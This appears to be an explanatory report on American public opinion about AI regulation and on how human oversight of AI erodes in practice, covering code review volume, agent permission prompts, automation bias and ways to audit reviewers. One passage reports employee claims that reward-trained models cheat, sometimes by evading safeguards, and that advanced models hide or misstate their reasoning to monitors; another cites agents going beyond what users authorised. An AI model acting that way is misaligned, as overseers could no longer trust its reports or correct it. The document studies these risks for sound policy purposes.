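About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Respondents could call every goal important, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. This is good evidence that most Americans want people to keep the final say. It doesn't show that they want a person to approve every loan or read every medical scan, especially if that made the service slower. One truck driver in the poll brought up the film *Terminator*, a very different concern from whether a bank clerk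 checks a form.

Americans may also be unusually worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. But people can want rules without being alarmed. In a British survey of 3,513 people, published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

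### Whom people would put in charge

Many people who want rules do not trust the government to write good ones. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period, so confidence seems to depend partly on who would be doing the regulating.

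In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do so and 37% who wanted the companies themselves to. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found that adults ranked developers fourth among those who should decide how AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The institute has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with Gallup's.

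Many people also distrust rules that companies write. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought the main purpose of such rules was to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought it was to protect the public. Amodei's and Altman's proposals might therefore be more popular if someone else had made them.

### When caution has a cost

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that such rules would let China take the lead. Pollsters have asked about this trade-off in several ways. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between careful development and a race to stay ahead. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative advocacy group, asked its version of the question before and after raising the prospect of China leading the world in AI.

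| Poll | Cautious choice | Fast choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| America's New Majority Project, 2024, after raising China | Put limits on AI development | Let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible | 50% to 33% |

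Raising the prospect of Chinese leadership increased support for the fastest development by 14 points, but more people still preferred caution. That result shows how people respond to an argument from one side. A description of AI agents breaking into a company might have moved them the other way. The mention of China can't explain the whole difference between the polls, because the Fox question mentioned it too. Respondents may also have found "limits" harsher than "careful".

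Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that the 1,741 registered voters surveyed also chose rules when asked to weigh them against the possible loss of America's lead in AI.

Gallup and Pew Research Center probably found much the same opinion on how much an American lead in AI matters. In Gallup's survey, 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%.

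Most people in the CBS News poll thought America had to develop AI faster than China, even though they also wanted America to slow down. If ChinaTalk is right that an American slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less to copy, the United States could slow down and still outpace China for a while. But few Americans share ChinaTalk's view that the United States is ahead. In Pew's survey, only 12% thought the United States was more advanced, while 36% thought China was. People who believe their country is behind have more reason to fear a delay, which makes the majorities for caution more impressive.

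However, these questions involve drawbacks that few people would notice in their daily lives, such as an American model coming out six months later. A higher price for a service they use at work would be a harder test of their support.

### Worry and use

Americans have kept using AI while worrying about it. The share who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Over roughly the same period, the share who use ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44%, though Pew changed the question slightly. About a quarter of adults now use a chatbot daily.

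Young adults use chatbots more than older people do, but 47% of those under 30 say AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

People can worry about AI and still use it without being hypocrites. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots made them more productive and 5% said less productive. More people expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years (40%) than to harm them personally (31%). A worried user who gives up her chatbot loses its help but does almost nothing to make AI safer, because millions of others would keep using theirs. She may reasonably keep using it and vote for rules that bind everyone. Navigator Research found that even the heaviest users wanted more regulation.

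AI developers earn as much from worried customers as from contented ones, so public concern puts little commercial pressure on them unless people switch to a more careful rival.

### What employees have asked for

People inside the companies know more about the models than outsiders do, and they stand to lose money from delay. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later if AI research began to get out of control, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

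The employees who signed wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures and made the stronger claim that slowing down alone was not viable for any developer. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work for weeks later that year without any obvious loss of customers, which supports the employees' milder wording.

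Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The statement is therefore good evidence that concern about speed reaches the top of these companies, but it does not show whether employees would resist a profitable release that their managers wanted. The number of signatures also does not show what share of all employees agreed.

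In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described sharper disagreement, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared executives would put profit before safety.

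The sources gave technical reasons. Models trained with rewards get better at cheating to earn them, sometimes by evading safeguards. Researchers have also relied on a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most advanced models reportedly hide some of it or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, more safety tests might not settle whether a model is fit for release.

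Two dozen sources are not enough to establish how many employees "many" means, and worried employees have more reason than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. But in August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had quoted another unnamed source on "real concern internally" among researchers. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had delayed its releases as well as its pre-training, according to the Axios article in Ya Libnan, but his confirmation does not show how widely employees share the fears.

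OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a good answer to the employees who want to keep models in-house, because a company could still use an internal model to build the next one.

### How experts rate competition

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from many countries to rate 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used a three-round Delphi process, in which experts answered anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and could then change their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

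Assuming companies and governments added no further safeguards, the experts rated competition and dangerous AI capabilities as the most severe risks, each averaging 3.49 out of 5. On average, they put the chance that competition would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% (uncertainty range 12.0% to 21.6%), compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

The 16.6% figure is an average of the experts' opinions about the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can yet check against events. A catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of mass death alone. The sample could not be random because no complete list of AI experts exists, and people willing to answer three rounds of questions about AI risks may worry about them more than their colleagues do.

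The experts were more hopeful about a scenario with practical safeguards. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but competition was not among them. But this scenario assumes that companies and governments put the safeguards in place, and competition is one of the main reasons they might not.

### From majority opinion to law

Political scientists disagree about how much majority opinion affects policy. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with the preferences of people at different incomes and of organised interest groups. After accounting for what rich people and interest groups wanted, it found that the average citizen's wishes had almost no independent effect on what the government did.

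Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) re-examined the data in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that the middle class and the rich wanted the same outcome in about 90% of cases. On the remaining 185 proposals, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Average citizens therefore often get what they want, though partly because richer people want it too. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* takes the more optimistic view that public opinion has a substantial effect on policy.

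Gallup found majorities for safety rules in every main group it examined, so a conflict between rich and middle-class voters probably does not explain the lack of AI law. Two findings from Gilens and Page are more relevant: organised business groups had influence of their own, and American government favours the status quo. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

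AI policy has so far matched public opinion. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, found that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected such a ban. Most people also want officials to be able to block a dangerous model, but giving them that power would take a new law.

A legislator also has to consider how strongly people feel. Suppose 800 of 1,000 voters favour a law on dangerous models, but only 10 would change their vote because of it, while 90 oppose the law and 20 of those would change their vote. A legislator who supports the law gains 10 votes and loses 20, even before its opponents spend any money.

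About two weeks before the November elections, Navigator Research reported that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but still ranked it below inflation and the economy. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party would handle it better than the other, so those who wanted to vote based on AI had no obvious party to choose.

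## How much oversight users keep once systems are in use

Most Americans want people to keep the final say over AI, but in daily use that often depends on employees who check an AI system's work between other tasks. A programmer who approves one change without reading it gives up very little control. If thousands of people do this every day, a company may no longer know what its AI systems are doing, even though nobody decided to stop checking. Kulveit and colleagues fear a gradual loss of human influence, which could happen through small lapses like these.

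### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a team submits 100 changes to its software each week and its reviewers have 50 hours to read them, or 30 minutes per change. If the team submits 200 changes with AI and the reviewers still have 50 hours, they can spend 15 minutes on each change, or keep spending 30 minutes and let 100 changes pile up every week. They can also leave some changes to an AI reviewer or let them through unread. Hiring more reviewers would solve the problem but use up part of the savings from AI.

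*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that faced this choice. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

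The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
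| Share that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number without any human comment roughly quadrupled. An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to add. Pull requests that did get a human comment also took longer at the slow end, where the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

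The company merged 85% of pull requests at the end of the study, down slightly from 91%, and the share it later reversed did not rise. Developers also did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing after their AI-written changes. A sudden collapse in quality is therefore unlikely. But a steady merge rate is poor evidence of good code when the check before merging has become easier to pass, and a company reverses a change only after somebody notices a fault. Neither figure would show an undiscovered security hole or code that nobody at the company understands.

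The company paid for AI tools without setting usage limits, so its experience may not be typical. Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors caused it.

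When people do review AI-written code, they may review it more closely than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than similar changes made without AI. The larger danger is probably the growing amount of code that people never examine closely.

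### Letting agents act without approval

Users who review only the finished code can miss what an agent did while writing it. For example, an agent might read a file of passwords and leave no trace in the program. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, therefore asks for permission by default before it runs commands or changes files, but users can turn these requests off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but watch for trouble and step in when needed.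 This could be better oversight, since someone who has just approved 200 harmless commands may not read the next one carefully.

However, users also interrupt for reasons other than noticing a mistake. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while others happened because the agent was slow or had already helped enough. If the same share applies to experienced users, they supplied context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The Decoder interprets the figures as showing that agents gained much more freedom without users intervening much more. Users can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes.

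A survey of 203 developers gives less reason to think that users who approve fewer actions make up for it in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that developers who gave agents more freedom were no more likely to use other safeguards, and tended to approve more actions without looking closely when the agent did ask. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others.

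Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many actions they approve. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so it cannot show how common these habits are among all developers.

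Users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Even if that many requests are harmless, users often can't tell which ones are, because a request to run a script may show only the script's name and not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative requests in 31. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect tiredness and pressure to deliver. Designers could be making a mistake if they take it as a sign of trust and make the agent ask less often.

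### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

People who work with a usually reliable system tend to accept its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the system gave no warning.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Doctors would probably stop trusting an AI system that was wrong this often, so the effect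 may be smaller in hospitals.

Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with AI training used ChatGPT-4o. DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* lists 44 participants. Wrong advice lowered the doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026). KAUST reports that the comparison group had no AI help, but the trial's abstract, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that the group received error-free advice. If the abstract is right, part of the drop is the lost benefit of good advice, and the harm done by bad advice is less than 14 points.

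Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested how time pressure affects people's reliance on an automated system. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered alone, then again after seeing the answer of a simulated system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing the system's answers improved their accuracy at every viewing time, and most at two seconds. But they still did worse on average than the system alone, and its wrong answers made them less accurate.

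Time pressure did not significantly increase how often people accepted the system's errors, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Hurry can weaken the judgement reviewers need to notice errors. In *The PERFORM Study*, a time limit cut doctors in training's accuracy on medical questions from 73% to 50%, a larger fall than for the AI models tested.

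A better display may not help reviewers either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in an agent's work. With a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and were more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

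People also miss many errors when no AI is involved. In trials cited by *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), scientists reviewing a paper found only a quarter to a third of the errors experimenters had planted, and training helped little. Review may therefore be no worse when an AI system replaces a human author, but a company that relies on review to catch the system's mistakes may be expecting too much.

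Employers may also have little reason to pay for careful checks. Suppose an AI system prepares invoices, 1% of them are wrong, and each check costs $5 of an employee's time. Finding each error then costs the company $500 on average. If an error costs only $300, the company saves money by not checking, even if the same error costs a customer another $5,000.

### Losing the skill to oversee

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI could make human oversight worse. People keep a skill by using it, and AI takes over the work that gave them practice. For example, a lawyer who learned to notice missing clauses by writing her own contracts may become worse at it after two years of reviewing AI-drafted ones. As the system improves, it also makes fewer mistakes, so she has fewer chances to learn what they look like.

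The argument is plausible, but it comes from an opinion article that reports no trial in which supervisors lost their skill this way. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice best, which supports part of the argument. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a similar pattern in radiography, where wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points for all participants. Neither result shows that experts lose their skill once AI does the work.

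Overseers don't always need to be able to do the work themselves. A manager can confirm that a delivery route reaches every customer without being able to find the shortest one. Losing the ability to do the work is riskier when there is no simple test of the result, such as when deciding whether a contract protects a client. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. This would take up some of the time that AI saves, so a company under pressure to cut costs may drop it.

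### Firms that hold back, and checks that can go

Many organisations still supervise their agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use across 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% restricted what agents could access. Most were also very worried about leaks of personal data and passwords. Fear of errors and security problems therefore limits autonomy in practice. Companies that could be sued for an agent's mistakes have another reason to go slowly, though neither source measures how much this matters.

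Some checking also does little good. In the face-matching experiment, the average person made the system's answers worse by overruling it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to an AI model scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases are simpler than patients, but a hospital should not assume that a doctor's check improves every answer.

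AI can also improve human checks. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant helped people check whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not answered a lawsuit. Their accuracy improved by 6%, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. This kind of help lets reviewers cover more cases per hour.

Before a company stops checking a system's work on a task, it can measure how often the system gets the task wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests waiting for about 3/*q* checks in a row without an error, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row would be (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to about 5% when *n* reaches 3/*q*. A company that can accept one error in 100 therefore needs about 300 clean checks,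 and one that can accept only one in 10,000 needs about 30,000. The checks must be independent, cover the same kind of task and be good enough to find the errors. The company would also need to restart the count after a major change to the model.

Anthropic tested an AI classifier that stands in for users' approval by blocking actions the user does not seem to have authorised. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything automatically, but arguably a step backwards for those who check each action carefully.

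### Telling oversight from a signature

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a company can put a person's name on every decision without giving that person any influence. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a human only to tick a box. Someone who saw only the approval records could not tell such a person from a careful reviewer.

Suppose two reviewers each examine 200 items, ten of which contain serious errors. Both reject ten items, so both approve 95%. One rejects nine bad items and one good one, while the other rejects one bad item and nine good ones. An observer can tell them apart only by knowing which items were bad. The most direct test is to plant realistic errors without warning and count how many the reviewers find, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. The test should run during a normal working day, because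 reviewers who know about it, or have extra time, will probably do better than usual.

The observer would also need to measure:

- how many items each reviewer handles in an hour, and how long a careful check takes;
- what share of the AI system's work and actions no person examines, especially those that are hard to reverse;
- how well reviewers can do the task, or explain the result, without the system's help;
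- how long it takes to stop the system after someone notices a problem, and whether the harm has already happened by then;
- what happens to reviewers who refuse or delay something that their managers want.

Companies already have some of this information, but it may not be in a useful form. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. Without a log, an observer can test whether reviewers catch planted errors but can't check whether they missed real ones in the past. Even reviewers who catch every planted error have little authority if their managers routinely overrule them to meet deadlines, so the observer should also follow a sample of the reviewers' refusals to see whether the company acted on them.
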